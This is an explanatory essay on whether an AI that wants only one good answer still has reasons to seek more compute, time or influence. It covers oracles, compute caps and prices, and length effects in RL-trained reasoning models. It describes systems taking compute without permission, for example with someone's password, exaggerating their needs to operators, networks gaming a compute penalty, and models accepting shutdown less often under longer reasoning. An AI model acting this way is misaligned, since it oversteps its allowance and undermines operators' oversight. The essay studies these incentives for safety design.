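# Instrumental incentives inside a single query: compute, time and the output channel

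## What it means to want only one good answer

In writing about artificial intelligence, an oracle is an AI that affects the world only by answering questions. Any further effect depends on what people do after reading its answers. A predictor is an oracle whose answers are probabilities or forecasts, such as a 30 per cent chance of rain tomorrow. Oracles have long appealed to people who worry about powerful AI, because an oracle seems to be useful without taking other actions in the world.

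A query is one question to an AI system, from when the system receives it to when it delivers the answer. The score is a number that measures how good the answer was, and it can be based on a known fact, a checking program, a later event such as whether it rained, or a human judge's assessment. A single-query objective scores the answer to the present query and gives no weight to anything else, including later queries. Researchers call a system myopic if its only goal is a high score on the present query or step.

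A system that wants only to give one good answer would have no later goals to protect, and so no obvious reason to avoid being switched off once it had answered. But it might still score better on that one question if it had more computing power, more time or more influence over its readers.

That worry is a small-scale version of instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals give reason to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI safety, compares a machine that makes paperclips, one that makes diamonds and one that keeps a single button pressed for as long as possible, all of which need matter and energy. The best policy for a goal U is the policy π that maximises the expected value E[U | π], and the claim is that for most goals this policy falls in the same broad class,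 such as "acquire resources". A machine does not have to want resources for their own sake to seek them. The entry gives the analogy of people on aeroplanes, nearly all of whom have bought tickets although hardly any of them enjoy buying tickets.

### Minsky's machine

In the best-known illustration, a machine's only goal is to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. More computing power would make a proof more likely or faster to find. The Earth's matter can be turned into computers, and nothing in the goal counts against using it, so the machine converts the whole planet, including the people on it.

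Most retellings credit this scenario to Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, but the attribution is less certain than its repetition suggests. In the third edition (2009) of their standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write that Minsky "once" suggested it, but the passage, which the forum post *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook* reproduces, gives no source. Eliezer Yudkowsky had already described the scenario in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), with the whole solar system as raw material, and named it the Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe. He credited Minsky from memory, in a glossary, and added that the original phrasing was slightly different.

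Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, gives a second recollection, of a conversation with Minsky in about 1990, when Minsky chaired his doctoral committee. In that version, the machine is trying to play perfect chess and turns the universe into computers. Minsky's published warning was vaguer. Muehlhauser, in *Minsky on AI risk in the 80s and 90s*, quotes his 1983 afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*, where Minsky warned that a careless design could lead powerful machines to put their goals ahead of ours. The quoted passage mentions neither Riemann nor planets made into computers. So Minsky very probably made the argument in conversation, but the Riemann version rests on Yudkowsky's memory and an unsourced line in a textbook. The Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* entry says the idea "possibly" originated with him, which is about the right level of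 confidence.

Yudkowsky made two points in 2001 that apply to a single query. First, he argues that converting the solar system into computers would remain desirable to the machine "in the absence of any goal content that notices the current configuration", even though it might add almost nothing to the chance of a proof. Second, he describes a once-off goal, which no future event can undo once the system has achieved it. After that point, the system's own survival is worth nothing to it. A single-query objective with a settled score is a goal of this kind, but that doesn't reduce the system's incentive to acquire computers before it answers.

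He also thought that only reckless designers would build such a machine. People want a proof for some further reason, need somebody alive to read it, and would not kill six billion people to get it. If the proof is the machine's only goal, the goal includes none of this context. Designers who choose a single-query objective leave the context out on purpose, hoping that such a narrow goal will do no harm.

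### Does answering a question take a goal?

A newcomer may object much earlier in the argument. A pocket calculator returns 56 for 7 × 8 without wanting anything, so why should a more capable answering machine be different?

Yudkowsky discusses this objection in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), where he calls it the most common opening remark from people who reinvent the idea of an oracle AI. He replies that the AI "needs goals in order to decide how to think". To answer a hard question, the system has to plan for itself what to find out, condense what it takes in, and pick one answer from all possible responses. In the case he had in mind, it also has to rewrite its own code until it is intelligent enough to do these things well. A random arrangement of the computer's memory would achieve none of this, so something must be steering the system towards a very small target.

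He thinks the contrary feeling comes from introspection. When someone asks the time and you say "7:30", you want to answer, even though it doesn't feel as if you want anything. You can answer only because you own a watch, earned the money to buy it, and learned as an infant to turn your head.

This does show that a good answer has optimisation behind it. It is less clear that the answerer must be optimising while it answers, and the watch example suggests otherwise, since the buying and the learning were over long before anyone asked. With the calculator, engineers did all the optimising when they chose the circuits, and no choice remains when somebody presses the keys. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) defines a goal-directed system as one that prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. By that definition,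 a chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, but a classifier whose training rewards only accurate probabilities is not, however good it gets.

The two positions differ on hard questions. A system with more approaches than it can try needs some way to rank them, and the natural criterion is how likely each is to improve the answer. Yudkowsky allows that one can quibble about whether to call this a goal. But the criterion sets no natural limit on what counts as an approach. If finding a better algorithm counts as a promising approach, so does finding a faster computer, if the system is able to do it.

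One of his examples, though, doesn't apply to a single-query objective. He imagines a badly built oracle filling the universe with tiny users who ask tiny, easy questions, but this would raise the oracle's score only if its objective added up scores over many questions.

### When the objective rewards a resource

Whether more computing power, time or influence is worth anything to such a system depends on the details of the case. The objective rewards a resource within a query only if

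- (a) more of it raises the expected score,
- (b) some choice open to the system can change how much of it the system has, and
- (c) the gain exceeds any price charged.

Let S(r) be the expected score when the system makes the best use of an amount r of the resource. The system starts with r₀, and some choice would give it r₁ but carry a penalty c, in the same units as the score. The choice is worthwhile if S(r₁) − S(r₀) > c. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one earns nothing, and an extra hour of calculation raises the chance of being right from 70 to 74 per cent. The expected gain is 0.04 points, so the extra hour is worthwhile at a penalty of 0.01 points an hour but not at 0.05. With no penalty, any gain is enough, which is why Yudkowsky's tiny increment can justify using a whole solar system.

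A drawback, such as a fee that the operators deduct, a missed deadline, or effort that would have done more good elsewhere, counts only if it affects the score. Harm to other people doesn't count unless the scoring rule includes it. Fox's *Computronium* (the word means matter in the best possible arrangement for computing) proposes nearly the same test, in which extra computing serves a goal as long as it improves results and doesn't take up matter, time or effort that the goal could use better. This covers (a) and (c) but omits (b), the condition that separates most existing machines from Minsky's.

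The pocket calculator does not meet condition (a) when it computes 7 × 8, because the answer is already exact. For 1 ÷ 3, more memory would give more decimal places, so (a) holds, but (b) does not, because nothing the calculator can do would get it more memory.

A chess program with a clock gets further, because searching more positions generally finds better moves, so both more time and more processors would help. The program decides how long to spend on a move, which satisfies (b) for time. But (b) fails for hardware, because the program can only move pieces and has no way to add a processor. (The chess machine that Drexler remembers differs on exactly this point. Russell and Norvig drew a similar moral, that a program that only plays chess still needs safeguards once it can learn and alter itself.) Time the program uses on one move is unavailable later in the game. If the query is a single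 move and only the quality of that move is scored, later moves carry no weight, and a perfectly myopic program would go on thinking until just before its time ran out. Myopia therefore removes the reasons to save anything for the future as well as the reasons to protect it.

A research assistant with internet access can meet all three conditions. If a user asks it which of two treatments for a rare disease has the better evidence, reading more papers and doing more calculation would improve the answer, at least for a while. The assistant can also choose how much to use of nearly every resource. It can search again, run an analysis, or perhaps rent a server if it has a payment card. Condition (c) depends on the operators, who can penalize each search, set a deadline, or fix a compute budget, meaning the amount of calculation they allow for one query. If they do none of these, the objective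 rewards every further step that improves the answer, however slightly.

A resource that meets the conditions may still not be the *best* means to a better answer. In Arbital's example, a traveller could reach San Francisco on a $20,000 ticket, which is better than staying at home but worse than a $400 ticket. The system may also not notice that a resource would help. According to Arbital, a program does not treat "acquire more computing power" as a strategy unless it understands that it is a program and that it does better on more hardware. However, a system can develop the habit of acquiring computing power without this understanding if programmers add hardware, results improve, and training then strengthens whatever behaviour preceded the improvement.

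### Three things called the objective

The possibility of such a habit exposes an ambiguity in the word "objective". People often switch between using it to mean the scoring rule, what training selects for, and what the trained system pursues.

Suppose a system writes proofs, and its scoring rule gives one point for each proof that a checking program accepts. Training runs the system on many thousands of problems and adjusts its internal numbers to make whatever led to high scores more likely. Those adjustments can favour behaviour that the rule does not score directly. If the developers add up scores over a session of twenty problems, training will favour actions in problem three that help with problem nine, even though the rule marks every proof separately. The trained system may pursue accepted proofs, may pursue something that coincided with them during training, or may not have goals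 in any meaningful sense.

Bengio and colleagues use standard names for two of the ways this goes wrong. Goal misspecification means that the goal as written can be read in a way its designers did not intend. Goal misgeneralisation means that the system behaved as intended throughout training and testing but had learned a different goal, which only becomes apparent later. A correct scoring rule therefore doesn't guarantee that the system learns the intended goal. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) accept that this limit applies to their own proposal in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Even with an honest objective, training picks one predictor from a very large space of possible ones, and which one it picks needs a separate argument.

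The three-part test applies to the scoring rule and shows what a system stands to gain. Whether a trained system would go after that gain depends on what training favoured and what the system came to pursue.

The Scientist AI is the most developed attempt to build an oracle with no stake in the world in any of these senses. Its Predictor takes a context x and a statement y and returns a probability that y is true given x. The target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that results from updating a starting set of beliefs on all the training data. Those data mostly record that somebody *claimed* something, so the system treats human statements as evidence to explain and does not learn to imitate them. It has no persistent goals and carries no memory between queries. For harder queries, a second learned component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements, such as the sketch of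 a proof, and the system averages over them. Separate code decides whether to release the answer. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an AI agent proposes deploying a software patch, and the Predictor forecasts the likely consequences. Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor "disinterested" because its training never favours one version of the model over another for the real-world effects of its answers. They base their argument that training will rarely produce a dangerous Predictor on this feature.

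## Extra computing power: what it is worth to one answer

Minsky's machine took over a planet to get computing power, which is the easiest to quantify of all the things an answering system might gain. Programmers had a practical reason to quantify it long before anybody worried about oracles. A chess program that examines every line of play spends most of its time on moves no sensible player would make, so it needs a way to choose which calculations to do and to decide when it has done enough.

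### The value of a computation

*Principles of metareasoning* (1991), by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, sets out the standard method for metareasoning, or reasoning about which reasoning to do. A calculation is worth the improvement you expect it to make to the final decision, minus the value of what it uses up, usually time or energy. The program should stop and act once no remaining calculation is worth more than zero.

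*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the idea to 1968, when Matheson framed the choice of calculations as a decision problem and I. J. Good independently proposed the same approach for chess. Russell and Wefald tested it on Othello in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989). Their program comfortably beat a standard search program while examining far fewer positions. Both programs judged positions by the same formula, so the advantage came from better choices about which positions to examine. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applied the idea to language models.

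The "expected improvement" from a computation has to include what it makes possible later. *Learning to select computations* (2017) therefore defines the value of a computation as the gain from doing it and then continuing in the best possible way, minus a penalty for the resources the whole sequence uses. A program that evaluates each computation only by its immediate effect tends to stop too early, because it often takes several computations to change a decision. Similarly, a plan to get more hardware may not improve the answer until its last step.

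This theory assumes that calculations have no effects outside the machine and that each one carries a penalty. Both assumptions are natural for a program on a fixed machine, but neither holds for Minsky's machine, which uses up a planet for its calculations and has a goal that doesn't penalize them.

### One question with numbers

Suppose a system's first guess at some question is right half the time, and that after c units of calculation the chance of a right answer is

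p(c) = 1 − 0.5·e^(−c/10).

Ten units raise the chance of a right answer to 0.816, and twenty raise it to 0.932. Every further ten units remove about 63 per cent of the remaining chance of a wrong answer. A right answer scores one point and a wrong one scores nothing, so p(c) is also the expected score.

The curve is invented, but its shape is realistic for some questions. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability q, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − q)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed this pattern for individual problems, using data from language models' repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems. They counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right, so the pattern fits best where something can recognise a right answer, as a proof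 checker can. Averaged over many problems, the failure rate falls much more slowly, because a few very hard problems keep it high. A system that cannot tell how hard its question is faces something closer to this slower decline. The model here assumes that the difficulty is known and fixed; a harder question would stretch the curve to the right.

If there is no penalty for calculation, the system always does better to continue than to stop. The gain from a little more calculation is 0.05·e^(−c/10) per unit, which shrinks toward zero but never reaches it. The hundredth unit still adds about two millionths of a point.

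Now let the operators deduct 0.001 points for each unit. The system does best to continue until the gain has fallen to the price:

0.05·e^(−c/10) = 0.001, so c = 10·ln 50 ≈ 39.

At that point p is 0.99. The penalty for the computing power used so far is about 0.039 points, which leaves an expected score of 0.951. One more unit would add 0.00095 to p but 0.001 to the penalty, so using it would slightly lower the expected score.

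The stopping point moves little when the price changes. At a tenth of the price, the system stops at about 62 units, with p at 0.999, and each further tenfold cut adds only another 23 units. But at a price of 0.05 or more, the system guesses without doing any calculation.

Hay and colleagues prove a more general limit. The best policy's expected number of calculations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the penalty per calculation. In the example, perfect information would raise the score by 0.5, so the limit is 500 units. This limit is far above 39, but it holds for any pattern of improvement that starts from the same score.

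However, this limit applies only to the average number of calculations. They also describe a choice in which the evidence can keep returning to an even balance, and whenever it does, the best policy is to gather more. No fixed number of calculations is therefore sure to be enough, although very long runs are exponentially unlikely. An operator who needs a guarantee for every query must cap the number of calculations as well as set a penalty for each one.

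### Caps and prices

A cap on compute is a simpler control than a penalty for using it. With a cap of 20 units and no penalty, the system uses all 20 and is right with probability 0.932. Removing the cap would add at most 0.068 points, which is the remaining probability of error.

The table compares four arrangements. Gains are in points, after any deductions for computing. The last column shows the most the system could gain from unlimited computing with no deductions.

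| Arrangement | Units used | Chance of a right answer | Gain from lifting the cap | Gain from free computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 20, no price | 20 | 0.932 | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| Price of 0.001, no cap | 39 | 0.990 | no cap | 0.049 |
| Price of 0.001, cap of 20 | 20 | 0.932 | 0.039 | 0.088 |
| Price of 0.001, cap of 50 | 39 | 0.990 | 0 | 0.049 |

A cap limits how much compute the system uses but leaves the incentive to get more. A penalty on each unit removes that incentive beyond a certain point. At 39 units, the system would turn down a fortieth even if the operators offered it with the usual penalty. With a penalty of 0.001 per unit and a cap of 50 units, the system never reaches the cap and has nothing to gain from lifting it.

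The last column shows that computing the operators don't charge for is still worth having, so a price removes the incentive only for computing they do charge for. Adding a price to a tight cap even makes free computing more attractive (0.088 points, compared with 0.068 under the cap alone), because the system would also avoid the charge for its first 20 units.

Small neural networks have shown most of this behaviour in training. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, built networks that could vary the number of calculation steps they used for each input. With no constraint, he writes, such a network tends to "ponder" each input for as long as possible, because that helps it avoid errors. He therefore penalised each step in the training objective and set a hard limit, usually of 100 steps. One task was to determine whether a list of 64 numbers contained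 an odd number of ones. Networks without the extra steps were wrong almost 40 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With extra steps and a penalty of 0.03 or less, average error fell below 5 per cent. In all his experiments the networks learned to use far fewer steps than the limit allowed, so the limit mattered mainly early in training.

The penalty on computing time was hard to set because the networks' behaviour was quite sensitive to it, and Graves saw no obvious way to choose a good value unless computing time and errors could both be expressed in something like money.

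A footnote to the paper describes networks that avoided the penalty on computation. In one variant, Graves gave each step some probability of being the last and penalised the *expected* number of steps. The networks learned to put most of the probability on stopping after the first step, but then ran for many more. They also made the numbers from the last step very large, so that these dominated the answer despite their small weight. This kept the expected number of steps low while the real number was high. The networks had no concept of a computer, and training favoured whatever reduced the total penalty. Still, the case illustrates that a penalty on computation limits only the quantity it measures.

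### A goal that is never quite finished

So far the incentive has come from doubt about a hard question, but it may remain when the question is easy or the system has already answered it. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that even a very modest goal can absorb unlimited resources. For example, an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips can, after making them, use spare resources to check that there really are 32 and that all of them meet the specification. It can then acquire more resources and keep checking, in case the earlier checks were faulty, because each further check still has some value, though less than the last.

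Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, quoted in John Danaher's summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, has a version in which the AI has to make a million paperclips. Bostrom adds that a sensible reasoner would never put the probability of having failed at exactly zero, since its evidence of success is always uncertain. The AI might therefore build an enormous computer to think more clearly about obscure ways it could have failed. Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, makes the same point with an enchanted broom that has to fill one cauldron. A broom that is 99.9 per cent sure the cauldron is full can still use any spare resources to become a little surer.

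The same argument applies to a single answer. A system that has worked out whether a large number is prime can repeat the calculation, then test its own hardware, then consider whether it misread the question. In the model, the remaining doubt is about one in 44,000 after 100 units and about one in a billion after 200. If the objective includes no penalty for using compute, it still rewards reducing that doubt further.

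If each unit of computing power deducts 0.001 points, the system stops with a 1 per cent doubt remaining. In this model, the doubt at the stopping point is always ten times the deduction per unit, so the system would get its doubt down to one in a billion only if each unit deducted a ten-billionth of a point. The residual-doubt argument therefore requires the deduction to be almost zero. Bostrom acknowledges this by attaching the condition that there be "no relevant cost". He also accepts that an agent whose intelligence uses up resources may prefer to have less of it, and gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which digests part of its own brain once it has attached itself to a rock and no longer needs to swim.

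Bostrom expects a sufficiently advanced agent to need far less effort to acquire extra resources, because one self-copying space probe could go on collecting them indefinitely after a single launch. His other condition is that the agent has nothing better to do. A person or a company nearly always has something better to do, but a system with a single-query objective has no other projects to spend resources on. However, *Superintelligence 12*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, observes that short time horizons make building infrastructure less worthwhile than working directly on the problem. A deadline of a few hours would make space probes useless to the system, but a single-query objective without a deadline does not provide that protection.

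Another common suggestion is satisficing, which means stopping at "good enough" instead of looking for the best result. Limiting the score achieves nothing here, because the score for a right-or-wrong question already has a maximum of one, and the system's remaining doubt is about whether it has reached that maximum. Limiting the probability of success that the system must reach is more useful. In the model, a system that needs to be only 95 per cent sure would stop after 23 units.

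Bostrom replies, according to Danaher, that nothing guarantees the AI would choose a way of reaching 95 per cent that people would find sensible. Stuart Armstrong goes further in a forum post called *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. He argues that if a system can rewrite itself, turning itself into a maximiser may be an easy way to reach its target. One reader gave the example of a satisficer on a game show with a target of nine paperclips. The show begins with a coin toss. If the satisficer loses, it gets eight paperclips. If it wins, it can take nine, or refuse them and get ten. It would take the nine, so its expected winnings before the toss are 8.5, which is below its target. A maximiser would hold out for ten, so its expected winnings would be nine. The satisficer can therefore meet its target only by becoming a maximiser before the toss.

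Other readers objected that a satisficer already above its target has no such reason to change, and they seem to be right. In the model, a system with a target of 95 per cent and a cap of 20 units reaches only 93.2, so it still has an incentive to get around the cap, though only for another three units. With a cap of 30, it can reach its target and has nothing to gain from more. But it is then indifferent between stopping at 23 units and using a whole data centre, since both are good enough. Armstrong's readers also noticed that his definition doesn't settle which of two satisfactory plans the satisficer will choose. Even a tiny price per unit would settle it in favour of 23 units, so satisficing works better with a price than alone.

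The residual-doubt argument fails for a fixed forward pass, which is one run of a neural network from input to output through a number of layers that its designers chose in advance. As Graves notes, the experimenter has to decide beforehand how much calculation each input gets. The network's answer may be quite uncertain, and more calculation might well help, but the network cannot continue. If it gives its answers as probabilities, the doubt can appear in the answer, as 93 per cent instead of 99. The argument can apply again once the system can choose to run another pass before it answers, as most current language models can.

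### Dividing, asking and taking

A system that has a choice can get more out of computing in three ways, which are easy to confuse when talking about an AI that "seeks compute".

The system can divide up the computing budget it already has. With 20 units, it might use 15 to find an answer and five to check it, or drop an approach that isn't working. Russell and Wefald's method is for making these choices, which are harmless in themselves because the system uses only what the operators have given it. However, *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* points out that working out which calculations to do can itself take an extremely large amount of computation.

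A system can also ask its operators for more computing power. It might report that it is 93 per cent sure of its answer and that another 19 units would make it 99 per cent sure. This is useful information, and the operators can refuse the request. But if the objective has no penalty for computation, it rewards the system for exaggerating the benefit to get more. A penalty of 0.001 per unit removes the reason to ask for more than 39 units in total. The operators also have to reply before the system delivers its answer, because computing power that arrives later cannot improve it.

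Finally, it can take more without permission, for example by using somebody's password to start extra servers. Some agents with tool access have done similar things. The incentive is the same as for asking for more, but nobody gets the chance to refuse.

Asking for more computing power and taking it both use up part of the budget. Suppose the system in the model has a cap and no price, and an attempt to get more uses *a* units of its budget. Even if success would bring unlimited computing, the attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is greater than 1 − e^(−*a*/10), whatever the size of the cap. An attempt that uses two units needs an 18 per cent chance, and one that uses ten needs 63 per cent. A quick request is therefore much easier to justify than an elaborate break-in, unless the break-in is very likely to work.

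The threat of being switched off the next day would not deter this system from stealing computing power, but the threat of losing points on this answer might, because the possible gain from taking more is small. If the operators give no points to any answer produced with stolen computing power, then under a cap of 20 units a theft puts 0.932 points at risk to gain at most 0.068. A chance of detection above about 7 per cent therefore makes theft lower the expected score. This works only if the operators discover the theft before the score is final. It also depends on the system starting from a fairly good answer, since a system with almost no chance of being right within its budget would have very little to lose.

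### Noticing that more would help

All of this matters only if the system considers getting more computing power. To plan for that, as Arbital points out, it has to understand that it is a program. In one forum discussion of oracles, a sceptic asked why an oracle would think of itself that way. It would know what oracles are in general, the sceptic said, but that is very different from reasoning that *it* is an oracle and should break out of its box to get a bigger computer.

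Another participant replied that answering hard questions requires learning new things, and that learning well requires a good model of oneself. The system has to work out what it knows, where the gaps are and how to fill them. The thought "I could answer this faster with more computing power" seemed very close to this kind of reasoning, and the participant could not see how to train a system to reason this way without also having that thought.

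This is plausible. A system that estimates the value of its next calculation has already worked out something close to the value of extra computing power, since both come from the same curve. But noticing that more computing power would help does not by itself create an incentive to get it. A student in an exam may know that another hour would help and still hand in the paper when time is up.

One possible rule is that the system may not expand its own brainpower. In an older forum exchange about a similar proposal, a critic asked what such a rule would forbid. Writing notes on paper expands a person's brainpower in a sense, because the paper holds what their memory can't. But if the rule allows notes, it isn't obvious how it would forbid turning the Earth into memory storage. The proposal's defender then suggested physically limiting the AI to taking in and sending out ones and zeros. The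 critic doubted that its effects would stop there, since the AI might interfere with its power supply, or switch its components on and off fast enough to send radio signals to nearby devices.

The difficulty has since become an ordinary engineering problem. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), on AI agents that operate computer programs through the screen as a person would, uses Russell and Wefald's accounting to decide how much effort to put into a task. It also notes that this effort is not all internal calculation, since the agent may have to do something in the program before it can get a piece of information, and a single tool may both return information and carry out actions. A meter that counts operations on particular chips needs no definition of brainpower, but it records a call to such a tool as a few operations, however much computing the tool does elsewhere.

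## Longer deliberation: what training on single answers has produced

Graves's networks were tiny, but developers now train large language models in a similar setup. The model receives a question with a checkable answer, writes out working of any length, and gets a score for the final answer. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model to do more of whatever scored well. Each answer gets its own score, so this is a single-query objective in everyday use.

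### How the training works

The best-documented early case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It began as a language model that had learned only to continue text. For each question, the model wrote 16 separate answers. Simple rules then scored them. For a mathematics problem, a program compared the final answer with the known one, and for a programming problem it ran the code on test cases. (A second rule rewarded the model for putting its working and its answer between the right markers.)

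The training program then compared each answer with the other 15. An answer with score r has an advantage of

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation,

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the 16 scores. If four answers are right and earn one point each, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Finally, the program adjusted the model's internal numbers to make the text of the right answers more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, none is better than average and the question teaches the model nothing.

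Models write in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and each token takes another forward pass. The length of an answer is therefore a fair measure of the computation behind it. DeepSeek's scoring rule didn't include length, so the model wasn't penalized for continuing. More working could also improve the answer, and the model chose when to stop, so all three conditions for an incentive held.

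During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Over the same period, without being taught to, it gave steadily longer answers, reaching thousands of tokens, and increasingly went back over its own work.

DeepSeek also raised the cap on length partway through training, from 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps to 65,536 for the remaining 2,200. Accuracy and response length both jumped when the cap went up, as one would expect when length is capped but not otherwise penalized. The likely reason is that an answer that reaches the limit before it states a result scores nothing, however good the working was.

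### Longer wrong answers

Many people took the answers' growing length as a sign that the model was learning to reason. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a second cause, which is that DeepSeek's training method, GRPO, divides each answer's contribution to the training update by its number of tokens.

Suppose the model gives two wrong answers to the same question, one of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, and both have an advantage of −1. Dividing each advantage by the answer's length gives −0.01 per token for the short answer and −0.001 for the long one, so training discourages the long answer's tokens only a tenth as strongly. If both answers were right, with advantages of +1, the same division would favour the short one. The model therefore learns to give shorter right answers and longer wrong ones.

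The scoring rule doesn't favor either wrong answer, because both earn exactly zero. The pressure toward length comes entirely from how the program turns scores into adjustments, so a model can learn to deliberate at length even though its objective never rewarded doing so. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reaches the same conclusion. In its experiments with a simpler training method, models that learned from both right and wrong answers wrote longer responses than models that learned only from right ones.

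Liu and colleagues removed the divisions by length and by the standard deviation, then trained a small model of 1.5 billion parameters on competition mathematics. Answers still grew longer as scores improved, but they no longer kept growing after the improvement had slowed, as they had under the original method. Wrong answers on the test problems also became much shorter. So some of the growth reflects a real gain from thinking longer and some is an artefact, though we can't determine the proportions for DeepSeek-R1-Zero from experiments on small models.

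Liu and colleagues inspected five open-source versions of an older training method and found the same flaw in all of them, even though the method's published formula does not divide by length. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from an earlier stage of training, where it does no harm because every text has the same length. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, lists the correction as a standard repair.

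### Penalties and budgets

Long answers are expensive, so developers have tried penalising length in training. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) sets out the simplest rule, which gives a right answer a reward of 1 − γ × length, where γ is a small number, and a wrong answer zero. Unlike the penalty per unit of computing in the previous section, this one applies only to right answers. If the model has a 5 per cent chance of being right, an extra token lowers its expected reward by only a twentieth of the full penalty. The rule therefore discourages long thinking least on the questions the model is least likely to get right.

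*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports a test in which every answer lost 0.005 points per token. The test used a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. After 50 training steps, the average answer had shrunk from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and accuracy had fallen from 53.9 to 35.6 per cent. The average score still rose, from 0.539 − 0.392 = 0.147 points to 0.356 − 0.147 = 0.209, because the shorter answers reduced the token penalty by more than they reduced accuracy. The developers had set the penalty too high for what they wanted.

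Applying the same length penalty to every question also causes problems. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a uniform penalty on each step of reasoning badly hurt results on AIME, whose problems need many steps. A penalty that varied from step to step cut the average answer from 4,676 tokens to 3,486 with no loss of accuracy. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) instead trained a small model to pick one of three modes for each problem, each with its own hard cap. Average length on a mathematics test fell by 41 per cent, from 4,796 tokens to 2,811. The brief modes were more accurate than the long one because the model had learned to reserve long reasoning for hard problems.

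A user may instead want to state a budget. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added an instruction such as "Think for 2,000 tokens" to each question and used the score

1 if the answer is right (otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |target length − actual length|.

The trained model missed its target by about 3 per cent on mathematics, but by 20 to 40 per cent on other subjects. The rule can also reward padding. A model with a target of 2,000 tokens that has the answer after 500 loses 0.45 points if it stops there. A second version removes this reward by treating the target as a maximum, so that a right answer exactly at the limit earns half a point and a shorter one earns more. This version was as accurate as a comparable model with no length training, and sometimes used half as many tokens as the first version.

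Each doubling of the length budget raised accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. The Korean model in the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) was trained in the same way, with budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

### When more thinking lowers accuracy

In the previous section's model, extra calculation could bring too little benefit to be worthwhile, but it never did any harm. In real language models, further reasoning can replace a right answer with a wrong one. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, tested nine models on tasks designed to provoke this. They varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the "controlled" experiments, they asked for a particular amount of reasoning. In the "natural" ones, they collected five answers to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest.

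In one task, the model reads that it has an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant statements about probability, and has to say how many fruits it has. Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time with little or no reasoning, but only 85 to 90 per cent of the time when it reasoned at length. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70 per cent on its shortest answers to 30 per cent on its longest. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was steadier, although it did badly when the question resembled a famous puzzle such as the birthday paradox.

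Another task was to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study were by far the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. When Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Showing it a few examples of students with their real grades largely corrected this. On logic puzzles with many interlocking clues, the longest answers tended to involve testing every possibility and doubting each deduction.

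In the natural experiments, where the models chose how long to reason, a model may have written a long answer because it had already gone wrong. This weakens the evidence that longer reasoning causes errors. DeepSeek-R1's collapse on the fruit question appeared only in those experiments. Claude Opus 4's decline is more convincing because it also appeared when the experimenters chose the length. These tasks were designed to cause failure, but on ordinary arithmetic tests the models stayed accurate however long they reasoned.

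In a separate test, Gema and colleagues asked models how they felt about being shut down. When Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its replies that accepted shutdown fell from 60 to 47 per cent. But o3's share rose from 72 to 76 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1's barely changed. Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model with a consistent decline. The replies were multiple-choice, so the test did not measure whether models would try to prevent a shutdown.

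Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) found the same turning point in ordinary mathematics. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, they trained three models under length penalties of different strengths. Accuracy usually rose with length to a peak and then levelled off or declined. On AIME 2024, the best version of a four-billion-parameter model scored 24.7 per cent with answers of about 6,600 tokens, while the version with no penalty scored 19.5 per cent with more than 12,000. One of the three models did as well or slightly better with no penalty.

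They also found that the answer each model gave most often to a problem kept getting more accurate as its reasoning got longer, even where single answers got worse. An invented example with two problems shows how both can happen. With short reasoning, the model is right 95 per cent of the time on the first problem and 45 per cent on the second, where one particular wrong answer comes up half the time. Its average is 70 per cent, but its most common answer is right on only the first problem. With long reasoning, it is right 65 per cent of the time on the first and 60 per cent on the second. The average drops to 62.5 per cent, but the most common answer is now right on both.

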